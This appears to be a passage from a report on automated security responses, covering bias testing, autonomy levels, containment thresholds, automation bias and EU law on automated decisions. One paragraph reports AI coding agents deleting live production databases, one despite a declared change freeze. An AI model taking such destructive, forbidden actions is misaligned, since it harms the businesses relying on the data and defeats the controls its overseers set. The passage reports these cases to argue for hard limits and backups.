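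The law addresses some of the same questions, but only for certain groups. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. At work, the protected characteristics are sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

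Being a traveller or a night worker isn't a protected characteristic, so the accountant would have to show, for example, that the rule against night logins mainly affects women because they more often work late after looking after children. Security would clearly be a legitimate aim, but her firm would have more trouble showing that isolating her laptop until morning was necessary if a prompt to her phone would have protected clients just as well.

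A case about electricity meters resembles the problem of shared addresses. In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the supplier CHEZ mounted the meters six to seven metres up, where residents couldn't read them, rather than at about 1.7 metres as it did elsewhere. CHEZ said this was because people there tampered with meters. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and wasn't Roma herself, complained. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, since she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but said that CHEZ could justify the practice only if no less restrictive method would work and the harm wasn't out of proportion. A company that blocks a whole neighbourhood's shared address because of a few abusers might have to justify the block in the same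 way.

Another ruling shows that this protection doesn't cover every geographical disparity. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer for additional proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The court found no direct or indirect ethnic discrimination, because a country of birth doesn't by itself establish someone's ethnic origin. An employee who has to pass an extra check because she logs in from Nigeria would similarly need to show that the rule disadvantages a particular ethnic group, not just everyone who is abroad.

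In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets employees challenge an employment practice that has a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and may still lose if it refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm. It is uncertain whether one night without a laptop would be serious enough for such a claim. A pattern of discipline based on flags would support one much better. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so enforcement depends more on employees bringing their own lawsuits.

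### Testing for bias without creating a new risk

Both an employee who suspects discrimination and an employer who wants to prevent it need figures by group. But an employer may not know its employees' ethnicity, religion or disabilities, and it often has good reasons not to ask. For example, a file listing them would be a target for intruders. The GDPR also prohibits processing such "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a firm can usually test for disparities by sex or age with records it already holds.

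*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has made the other tests easier to carry out lawfully. The EU's AI Act previously allowed only the providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A firm that runs an AI detector can therefore rely on Article 4a whether or not the detector counts as high-risk. The reason given in recital 9 is that bias can also arise from the way an organisation uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk category.

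The permission covers only testing that is strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The firm must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit and record access to the sensitive data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, delete it once the bias is corrected and document why it needed the data. It also mustn't pass the data to other parties, which appears to stop the accountant's firm from sending employees' ethnicity to the vendor, even though the vendor may be the only one able to fix the detector. Article 4a creates no obligation to test, so a firm can choose not to unless another law requires it.

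Researchers are working on ways to measure disparities while revealing less. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a method that uses probabilities instead of definite group labels. If an employee has an estimated 70% chance of belonging to a group, a false flag on that employee counts as 0.7 of a false flag for the group. The software then divides the group's total by the sum of everyone's probabilities of belonging to it. One party marks the false flags and encrypts the marks, and another combines them into group figures. The result is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities, and guessing employees' ethnicity is itself sensitive.

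The method's "false positive rate" divides by everyone in the group, whereas the standard rate divides by only the harmless cases. The difference hardly matters when attacks are rare, as in group A of the earlier example, where the two rates would be 0.99% and 1%. Knowing which flags were false is a much bigger problem. If nearly half of all flags go uninvestigated, as SANS reported, the firm can't assume that the investigated ones are typical. Missed attacks are even harder to count, so a firm can seldom establish that it protects every group equally well.

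Small firms may also have too few wrongly flagged employees to distinguish unequal treatment from chance. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 employees belong to a minority and everyone faces the same risk, a detector that wrongly flags 40 people in a year should flag two from the minority on average. But there is about a one-in-seven chance that it will flag four or more, so a rate twice as high as expected would be weak evidence of unequal risk. Vendors could pool results from many customers, but the bar on passing sensitive data to other parties makes that difficult for the characteristics that matter most.

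A firm can still learn a good deal about disparities in flagging without sensitive data. It can compare false flags by office, shift, type of contract and type of connection, which may reveal the cause of a disparity sooner than a breakdown by ethnicity would. It can also replay real logins through the detector with one detail changed, such as the country or the kind of address, and see how much the score changes. If switching only from a shared mobile address to a private one lowers the accountant's score from 84 to 60, the firm has found a rule worth reconsidering.

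## When software may act without waiting for a person

An unfair or mistaken rule does the most damage when software acts on it before a person has checked the result. If the flag had only sent the accountant's login to an analyst for review, she would have filed on time, however faulty the detector was. Operators let software act first because intruders move fast. Whether that is defensible depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm a wrong block does before somebody reverses it.

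### Degrees of autonomy

An operator can give its software four degrees of freedom:

- Advise: the software recommends isolating the laptop, and an analyst decides and does it.
- Act after approval: the software prepares the isolation and carries it out once an analyst agrees.
- Act unless vetoed: the software announces the isolation and goes ahead unless an analyst stops it.
- Act and report: the software isolates the laptop and tells the analyst afterwards.

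Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether a person should approve each action or set limits in advance and supervise. In practice, the answer also depends on overnight staffing. If nobody is on duty at 3 a.m., nobody can veto the software's actions, so it goes ahead. If it needs approval first, it does nothing until morning.

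The names of settings can mislead too. Microsoft's Defender security suite has a level called "Semi - require approval for all folders". Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* says that at this level "All remediation actions require approval". But Microsoft's configuration guide says the semi-automatic level lets attack disruption, the suite's automatic containment feature, act without manual approval. An operator could easily choose this level believing that a person would approve every isolation.

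Responses also differ in how much they disrupt someone's work and how easily an operator can reverse them.

| Response | Effect on someone wrongly flagged | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Login challenge | A few seconds' work | Her answer |
| Slowing or blocking one kind of connection | One task fails | Nothing, if the block expires |
| Isolating a laptop | She can't work on that machine | Release by the operator |
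| Suspending an account | She loses access on every device | Reactivation, and perhaps restarting whatever depended on the account |
| Deleting files or wiping a machine | She may lose work for good | A backup, if there is one |

An action's severity doesn't always depend on whether it can be reversed. Deleting a temporary file is permanent but trivial. Isolating a hospital's medication server can be reversed with one click, but ten minutes without the server could kill a patient.

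### What deployed systems do

Microsoft's attack disruption feature targets attacks in progress, such as ransomware. According to Microsoft, the software combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them. It can cut off a suspicious device, suspend an account, or restrict the account only on protected devices, which leaves normal business communication running where possible. A newer action, still in preview, isolates a device for a limited time. Microsoft contrasts the feature with blocking based on a single indicator, so one odd login would probably not trigger it.

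The operator's security team can undo every action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff release a device or account by clicking on it in the incident view. Operators can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices and addresses, though Microsoft advises against it. To switch the feature off entirely, they have to open a support case and explain why. The banners, tags and emails that Microsoft describes are for the security team, so it is up to the operator to tell anyone who has lost their connection.

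Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for containment, and by confidence it means precision. If that is right, at most one containment in 100 is wrong. This is stricter than the 90% Microsoft required for the recommendations described earlier, as it should be when nobody checks the result first. But Microsoft itself classifies which detections were correct, partly with machine learning, and publishes no breakdown of the figure by action or type of customer.

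Darktrace, a British vendor, offers more gradual responses. Its software can block only the suspicious connection, or restrict a device to what is normal for it or for similar devices, before quarantining it completely. Restricting the accountant's device to its normal behaviour might have let her reach the filing service she uses every week while stopping a thief from copying the whole client archive. Operators can limit autonomous action to certain hours or devices, or have a person confirm each step. Darktrace reports that many customers start with confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks.

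A few weeks will seldom provide enough evidence to decide whether software may act without waiting for a person. Software with a precision of 99% would get 300 containments in a row right about 5% of the time, so a firm that has seen no mistakes needs about 300 containments before it can be 95% confident that precision is at least 99%. A small accounting firm may not see that many in ten years.

CrowdStrike, an American vendor, offers an AI agent called Charlotte that sorts flags. The company claims that the agent is more than 98% accurate, measured against analysts' decisions. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025) reports that the agent's verdict can trigger the isolation of a machine within limits the customer sets.

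Agents with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. An agent with a 2% error rate would misjudge about 22 of the 1,099 daily flags in the earlier example. If all 22 were harmless sessions that it took for attacks, about 82% of its isolations would be correct. If all 22 were attacks that it dismissed, every isolation would be correct, but it would miss more than a fifth of the 99 attacks.

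### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that breakout time averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and that the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group tricked employees by phone, and it didn't need to break into another machine because the accounts already gave it access to the data.

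CrowdStrike sells products that respond quickly, so it has an interest in these figures. Breakout time also leaves out intruders who gave up or were stopped before reaching another system. Even so, the figures suggest that human review can be too slow. If investigating a flag takes ten minutes, an analyst could stop an average breakout by starting at once, but not after dealing with 50 other flags, and nobody could investigate properly in four minutes.

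In *Cyber Autonomy*, Ko (2020) argues that problems arising at machine speed need solutions at machine speed, and that full autonomy is "the only viable option we have so far". Ko is writing mainly about finding and repairing software flaws, and uses "autonomy" to mean a partnership in which people still set the strategy. Ko also accepts that operators can't abruptly shut down some systems, such as the software that runs a nuclear power plant.

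The argument for letting software act alone because it is faster than a person is strongest in the first few minutes. Speed can justify isolating an accountant's laptop at 3 a.m. without asking anyone, but not keeping it isolated at 6 a.m., when somebody has had three hours to investigate.

### How sure the software should be

Decision theory offers a simple rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that a flag reflects a real attack, C the cost of a wrong block, and L the loss from delay if the attack is real. Acting at once costs C when there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting costs L when there is an attack, so its expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when

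p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a delay in responding to a real intrusion would cost 50,000 euros. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs 500 euros, the threshold for isolating it is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. For a hospital server that costs 1,000,000 euros to isolate wrongly, the threshold is about 95%. Evidence that easily justifies isolating the laptop can therefore be far too weak to justify isolating the server.

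For an ordinary flag from the detector in the earlier example, p is about 9%, so under the rule the software should isolate the accountant's laptop. But if a wrong isolation would cost more than about 4,950 euros, the software should wait. A missed deadline could cost that much if it leads to a penalty and the loss of a client.

The rule requires a probability, and the accountant's score of 84 out of 100 isn't one. A vendor's precision figure is only a rough substitute, because it is an average across customers and precision varies with the base rate. Suppose a detector has 99% precision across all of a vendor's customers, but one hospital has a tenth as many attacks per session as the others. With the same detection and false positive rates, its precision there would be about 91%, which is too low for the server.

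Operators can also misjudge L, the loss from waiting, which may be much less than the total damage an attack could do. If an analyst always responds within ten minutes, L is only the damage a thief can do in those ten minutes, so a firm that pays for a night shift can let its software act less readily. A hospital, however, might lose 10 million euros if ransomware spread while it waited for an analyst, which would lower the server's threshold from 95% to about 9%.

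The simple rule also leaves out milder responses. Suppose a prompt to the accountant's phone costs one euro and stops 95% of thieves. Compared with the prompt, isolating the laptop would save another 2,500 euros on average in a real attack (5% of 50,000) but add 499 euros to the cost of a mistake. Isolation is therefore worthwhile only if p exceeds 499 / (499 + 2,500), or about 17%. The firm should send the prompt when p is 9%, but isolate the laptop if a second check like the one described earlier has raised p to almost 90%.

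### When one person bears the cost

The rule adds up costs regardless of who bears them. The firm and its clients gain from quick isolation, while the accountant loses a night's work. If the firm counts only its own costs, it might put C at 50 euros instead of 500, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. Bystanders are also easy to overlook. If 300 people share a mobile address and each loses 20 euros' worth of time when the firm blocks it, C is 6,000 euros and the threshold rises to almost 11%.

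Automatic action can be unjust even when its total benefits outweigh its total harms, counting everyone affected. If a hospital's software isolates a server and a patient dies because staff can't see her allergies, the money saved by stopping other attacks doesn't justify her death to her family. In an ordinary firm, the same few night workers and travellers may repeatedly lose their connections to protect colleagues who never lose theirs.

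Operators can reduce this unfairness by choosing responses that are easy to reverse. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". He proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of limited, reversible actions that the software may take immediately. People would audit a sample of these actions afterwards. Blocking an address would qualify if the block expires automatically. Isolating a machine in live use would qualify only if the operator has tested automatic restoration, and would otherwise need a person's approval. If an action falls outside the envelope and can't wait for approval, the software must not take it. Ghanem has not tested this framework in practice, but one incident in 2026 supports requiring tested restoration.

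On 19 May that year, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, in an automated action that affected many customers. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Railway regained access within about ten minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway had to recover its disks, computers and network connections separately. Customers' software running on other companies' machines also became unreachable, because Railway's network depended on routing information held at Google. During the recovery, the code-hosting service GitHub limited the resulting burst of requests, which stopped some users from logging in.

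TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* reports Railway's complaint that Google took nearly an hour to engage with it. Railway accepts responsibility for relying so heavily on one supplier. Khanduri and De Arkland don't give Google's reason for the suspension, which may have had nothing to do with a suspected intrusion. Still, the case illustrates how much damage can remain after an operator technically undoes a containment measure.

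Time limits protect people even if nobody gets round to helping them. If the isolation expired after 30 minutes unless an analyst renewed it, the accountant would be back online by 3.30 a.m. without having to persuade anyone. A thief who waited would also get back online, so the firm would need to require a fresh identity check as well.

It makes sense to exempt critical systems such as the hospital server, where a mistake could be disastrous. Microsoft warns that exemptions weaken protection, and an intruder who learned of one would know where to hide. Exemptions can also be unfair if directors exempt their own accounts and leave everyone else's subject to automatic suspension.

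Compensation most directly addresses the complaint that one person is made worse off to protect others. If the firm covers the client's late-filing penalty, pays the accountant for her lost hours and keeps the flag off her record, it bears most of C itself and has a reason to keep C low. No payment can make up for a patient's death, so where lives are at stake, the operator has to prevent the harm.

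### When containment goes wrong

The best-documented mistakes come from a single faulty rule or update that reaches many customers at once. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software quarantined svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs in order to run, and affected computers kept restarting. In November 2025, Microsoft Defender flagged harmless activity by svchost.exe and by PowerShell, a standard Windows tool. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) attributes this to an apparent fault in a recent update. The effects were much milder than in 2010. Users received repeated notifications, and some webcams may have stopped working as a result.

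A false detection in spring 2026 did more harm. DigiCert, which issues certificates that computers use to check whether websites and programs are genuine, had suffered a security incident and revoked 60 certificates. To protect customers quickly, Microsoft added a detection rule to Defender. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that the rule was too broad. After an update on 30 April, Defender flagged legitimate DigiCert root certificates and removed them from some machines.

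According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the rule matched two certificates present on virtually every Windows computer. Some administrators spent hours working out why their services had failed, and others reinstalled the operating system after seeing a Trojan warning. Microsoft corrected the rule within days, but those administrators had already lost the time.

Defender has also briefly flagged links to Google Search, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. The worldwide outage of July 2024 had a similar cause, a faulty CrowdStrike update, but it crashed computers rather than containing them.

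Mistakes that happen together do more harm than the threshold rule suggests, because the rule is applied to each flag separately. Suppose a provider that monitors many firms carries out 10,000 containments a year with 99% precision. If its 100 mistakes are spread over the year, its analysts get about two a week and can correct them quickly, but if they all happen on one morning, some people may wait all day. An operator can limit the damage by capping how many machines the software may contain in an hour before a person has to step in. Microsoft reports that it runs new attack disruption detectors in an audit mode before release and then deploys them gradually, which should also help.

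Published cases of an AI security agent wrongly containing someone are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, since operators have little reason to publicise them. The best-known accidents involving agents are deletions of data. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) describes an AI coding agent that wiped PocketOS's production database during a routine task, causing an outage of more than 30 hours. In a 2025 case that Ghanem recounts, a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes, and the company recovered the data from a snapshot.

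Neither agent was defending a network, but a security agent with similar access could do similar damage. Telling an agent to be careful is a weak safeguard. IANS reports expert advice to set hard limits on what agents can do and to keep backups where the agents can't reach them.

### When approval is a real check

The administrators who reinstalled their systems over a false Trojan warning made the software's mistake worse. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and complacency is the related tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey that found both in experts as well as novices, and found that training did little to prevent them. Better software can make the problem worse. If 99 containments in 100 are correct, an analyst who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and may go months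 without noticing a mistake.

The number of flags adds to the pressure. CrowdStrike reports that its threat hunters' systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, which result in about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or about one for every 142,000 leads. The company calls manual review on this scale unfeasible. Even in the smaller example earlier, three analysts would have little more than a minute for each of the 1,099 daily flags.

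Requiring approval can also fail because nobody gives it. Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes a customer whose software did not stop an attack because it was waiting for approval that the security team didn't give. Cybersecurity Dive's sponsored article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026) reports a survey in which 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027.

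Approval improves precision only if analysts approve isolation more often for real attacks than for false alarms. Suppose they approve it 95% of the time in both cases. The firm would isolate the laptops behind about 94 attacks and 950 harmless sessions, so its precision would still be 9%. Approval would prevent 50 wrong isolations, but analysts would reject flags for real attacks at the same rate.

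Competent analysts would do much better. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues described earlier, security staff judged 83% of real alarms correctly. At that rate for both attacks and harmless sessions, analysts would approve isolation for about 82 attacks and 170 harmless sessions. Precision would rise to about 33% and wrong isolations would fall by 830 a day, but 17 attacks would get through. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on C and L, and on how much an intruder can do while the analyst decides.

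Analysts also need to reach their own judgement. Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether two checks are independent:

ρ = P(both fail) / [P(first fails) × P(second fails)]

A ratio of 1 means that the checks fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem applies this ratio to flaws in software, but it can be adapted to a detector's flags. Suppose an analyst who sees only the raw records mistakes 17% of harmless sessions for attacks. After learning that the detector has flagged a session, the same analyst makes that mistake 51% of the time. The ratio is then 3, and the analyst prevents only about half of the detector's false isolations instead of five in six.

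Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. He cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance. An analyst's approval is only a formality if the analyst never overrules software that sometimes makes mistakes. Ghanem also advises operators to insert known errors among the cases under review and count how many the reviewers catch.

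Another AI model can provide a second check, as in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, but different models often make the same mistakes. Ghanem describes a 2026 study of programs written by different models, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A firm whose detector and checking agent rely on similar models should therefore test how often both are wrong about the same login.

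Ghanem predicts that when there are too many flags to review properly, auditing a sample of automatic actions will catch more mistakes than having a person approve each action in advance. This is still a hypothesis. An audit the following week would come too late for the accountant's deadline, but it could help the next traveller if it led the firm to change the rule.

Prior approval makes most sense for actions that are severe, hard to reverse and not urgent, such as wiping a machine. When an accountant's laptop triggers an alert at 3 a.m. and she doesn't answer a prompt, a firm with few analysts would do better to let the software isolate the laptop. It should then require an analyst's approval to keep the laptop isolated for more than half an hour. That may give the analyst time to call her and learn that she is finishing a client's filing from a hotel.

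## When a block counts as an automated decision in data protection law

Letting software isolate a laptop at once, with an analyst to confirm within half an hour, may be good policy, but in Europe it must also be lawful. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a general ban with exceptions, so it protects an employee even if she doesn't object.

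The ban has three conditions. There must be a decision about a person, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for her or affect her "similarly significantly". If isolating an accountant's laptop meets all three, her firm needs an exception to justify it, and she gains a right to learn how the software produced the decision.

### A decision about a person

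The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court of Justice reads the word broadly to include many kinds of act that can affect someone. A command that isolates a laptop could therefore qualify, even though nobody writes it down or calls it a decision.

The software must also process data about someone the operator can identify. This is easy to show for a laptop assigned to one employee and harder for an internet address. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that even an address that changes with each connection can be personal data for a website operator, provided the operator has legal means to have the internet provider identify the user. A firewall that drops a single packet may therefore be processing personal data. Article 22 still doesn't apply, because the sender's computer normally sends the packet again and the user notices nothing.

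A blocked shared address is a harder case because the operator could argue that it made a decision about an address, not about any of the 300 people using it. But under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, a person can be significantly affected because of what other people did. Their example is a card company that cuts a customer's credit limit after analysing other customers who live in the same area and use the same shops. A traveller who can't log in because a stranger abused the same mobile address is in much the same position.

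Her claim is strongest if the software has identified her account and refuses the login because of the address. If the operator discards the traffic before anyone logs in and cannot identify the users, the GDPR probably doesn't apply. This is awkward, because an operator that blocks people without knowing who they are owes them less than one that has checked.

### Solely automated

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. Under the 2018 guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of March 2025 went further. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft requires reviewers to be able to overrule the software and to do so when the case warrants it.

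The accountant's firm can't show that people were involved in the decision just by pointing out that they chose the threshold and switched on automatic isolation. People design and configure all software, so on this view no decision would ever be solely automated.

A later review also does not change how the software made the original decision. An analyst who opens the case at 8 a.m. played no part in the decision to isolate the laptop at 3 a.m., though the review may be one of the safeguards the law requires. If the analyst considers the evidence at 3.30 a.m. and keeps the laptop isolated, a person has made a new decision. The time limit suggested earlier would therefore confine the solely automated decision to half an hour.

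### Legal or similarly significant effects

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by cancelling a contract. Isolating a laptop does not change the accountant's employment contract, so her case depends on whether the effect was "similarly" significant. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The criteria in the 2018 guidelines are whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

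Losing access to a laptop for one night is much less serious than losing a job. But it can have lasting consequences if the employee misses a filing deadline, the client leaves and the firm blames her. The law doesn't make clear whether to judge a decision to isolate a laptop by its usual effects or by its effects in the particular case. The guidelines refer to a decision's potential effects, which suggests that an operator should consider any harm it could foresee. An accounting firm can foresee that its employees will have deadlines, but it may not know that one of them has a deadline that night.

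### When a score is itself the decision

Many detectors only produce a risk score, and a person then acts on it. The Court of Justice considered this division of labour in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting how likely someone is to repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to disclose how it weighted the data, because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

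The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the agency, which did.

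The ruling could apply to a company that monitors other firms' networks and sends their managers risk scores for individual employees. If a manager receives 100 high scores in a year and suspends the employee in 97 of those cases, the score may count as the decision even though the manager signs every suspension. The high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, because a careful manager would also suspend 97 employees if 97 of the scores were right. It would help to know what the manager did about the wrong scores and whether they looked at anything besides the score.

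*SCHUFA* matters less when the same firm produces the score and acts on it, because there is no gap between two organisations. The issue is then whether the manager's involvement is meaningful. A score that only moves the accountant's case up an analyst's queue is even further from being a decision under Article 22, unless the case's place in the queue effectively determines how long the accountant stays cut off.

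### Uber, Ola and symbolic review

The closest precedents concern drivers whom ride-hailing companies suspected of fraud. Several cases began in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), in April 2021 a court relied on Article 22 to annul Uber's dismissal of several drivers and ordered the company to reactivate their accounts within a week. Uber hadn't defended the case, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a court would decide a contested claim.

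On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on contested claims by other drivers in three linked cases against Uber and its competitor Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that its software only detected possible fraud, by applying dozens of rules. Uber said two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to look beyond the software's information.

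Uber couldn't explain how its reviewers had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, although on paper its review process resembles that of a well-run security operations centre. There was also no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked from Kraków and that the court had no examples of a conversation with a driver determining the outcome. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the court overturned the first court's finding and concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

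The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation. Nobody disputed the interview, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved and did not treat the decision as automated. The equivalent at the accountant's firm would be an analyst who phones her before isolating the laptop, asks where she is and records the answer.

The Ola case is closer still to behaviour analytics, because it included a "fraud probability score" that Ola calculated for each driver. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal granted most of the drivers' requests for information about such systems. The court considered the provision it applied to be limited to Article 22 decisions, so it must have treated the score as one. This depended on the score's role in how Ola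 treated drivers, because a fraud score that nobody used would have no significant effect.

The drivers did not get their explanations straight away after winning in court. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

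### A fine for temporary blocks

The Court of Appeal's findings concerned permanent deactivations, but a detector more often cuts someone off for a few hours. A more directly relevant decision came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because the company's software had temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud.

The case, which covered events between 2018 and 2022, began with a 2020 complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, on behalf of 171 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, explains that the temporary blocks counted as automated decisions because no person took part in them and they significantly affected drivers, who couldn't accept rides or earn money while their accounts were blocked. The same reasoning applied to temporary and permanent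 deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

In the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling writes that Uber's software suspended drivers who seemed to have taken needless detours to increase the fare, or to have accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated a driver for fraud without human review. It also denied having automated the permanent deactivations for low ratings, which affected 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

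The authority evidently didn't think that brevity excused the suspensions. In 2021, the Amsterdam district court had taken the opposite view, that a temporary block was too short to have a significant effect. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

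Until one does, the decision shows how regulators may argue, but not necessarily what the law requires. The size of the fine is also a poor guide to what a small operator would face. PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a maximum of 4%.

### How far the fraud cases apply to intrusion detection

All these cases concern fraud rather than network intrusion, but their reasoning about human review applies almost unchanged. Like Uber's risk team, a night-shift security analyst decides from a distance whether to accept software's finding that someone's conduct is suspicious. If anything, the analyst is more likely to approve a flag without examining it, because there are so many to review. An operator that relies on human approval should be able to show what the analyst examined and how often analysts overrule the software.

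The findings about significant effects apply less well here. A driver whose account is blocked earns nothing, but a salaried accountant who is locked out for a night is normally still paid. A freelance bookkeeper paid by the job who loses access to a client's network is closer to the drivers. So is an employee whose account is suspended for a week during an investigation, if colleagues take over her clients.

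A fraud flag also accuses the driver, whereas a flag on an unusual login may suggest that the accountant is the victim of a thief. The login flag is less insulting, but Article 22 is concerned with a decision's effect on a person, and the accountant can't work whether she is seen as a suspect or a victim.

The most important difference is urgency. A driver who takes a detour costs a passenger a few euros, and Uber could have asked an employee to look into it the next day. An intruder can steal a firm's data within minutes. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that Uber's decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". If intrusion detection followed this literally, an intruder could finish stealing the data before an analyst had read the flag. Urgency doesn't make an isolation less automated, however, so it is relevant to whether an exception to Article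 22 applies, not to whether the article itself applies.

| Event | Does Article 22 apply? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall drops a packet | No | The computer sends it again |
| An operator blocks a shared address | Seldom | Whether the operator can identify the users, and whether they lose an essential service |
| Software isolates the accountant's laptop | Possibly | How long it lasts and what she could foreseeably lose |
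| Software suspends a worker's account | Usually, if it stops her earning | Whether a person really decided |
| A manager receives a risk score | Yes, if the manager nearly always follows it and the consequences are serious | What the manager checks besides the score |

The accountant's case is borderline. If the firm had reconnected her after half an hour, Article 22 would probably not apply. But it left her cut off until morning with nobody on duty to help, which makes a significant effect much easier to establish.

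People who find work through digital platforms have stronger protection under a separate law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which EU member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. The directive has no general exception for suspected intrusions, so a platform that thinks a thief is using a driver's account may have to use a milder measure than suspension, such as a new identity check, until a person can decide. The directive doesn't cover an ordinary employer like the accountant's.

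### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with significant effects only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Consent is as poor a basis for an employer's automated decisions as it is for monitoring.

The contract exception looks more promising, since the accountant has an employment contract with her firm. But the decision must be necessary for entering into or performing that contract, and under the 2018 guidelines it isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would be effective. A prompt to her phone is less intrusive and would usually work. If she doesn't answer it and nobody is on duty, the firm has a much better argument that waiting would defeat the purpose of the block. It is still debatable whether protecting other people's files is necessary to perform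 her own contract. The exception can't apply to a website visitor who has no contract with the operator.

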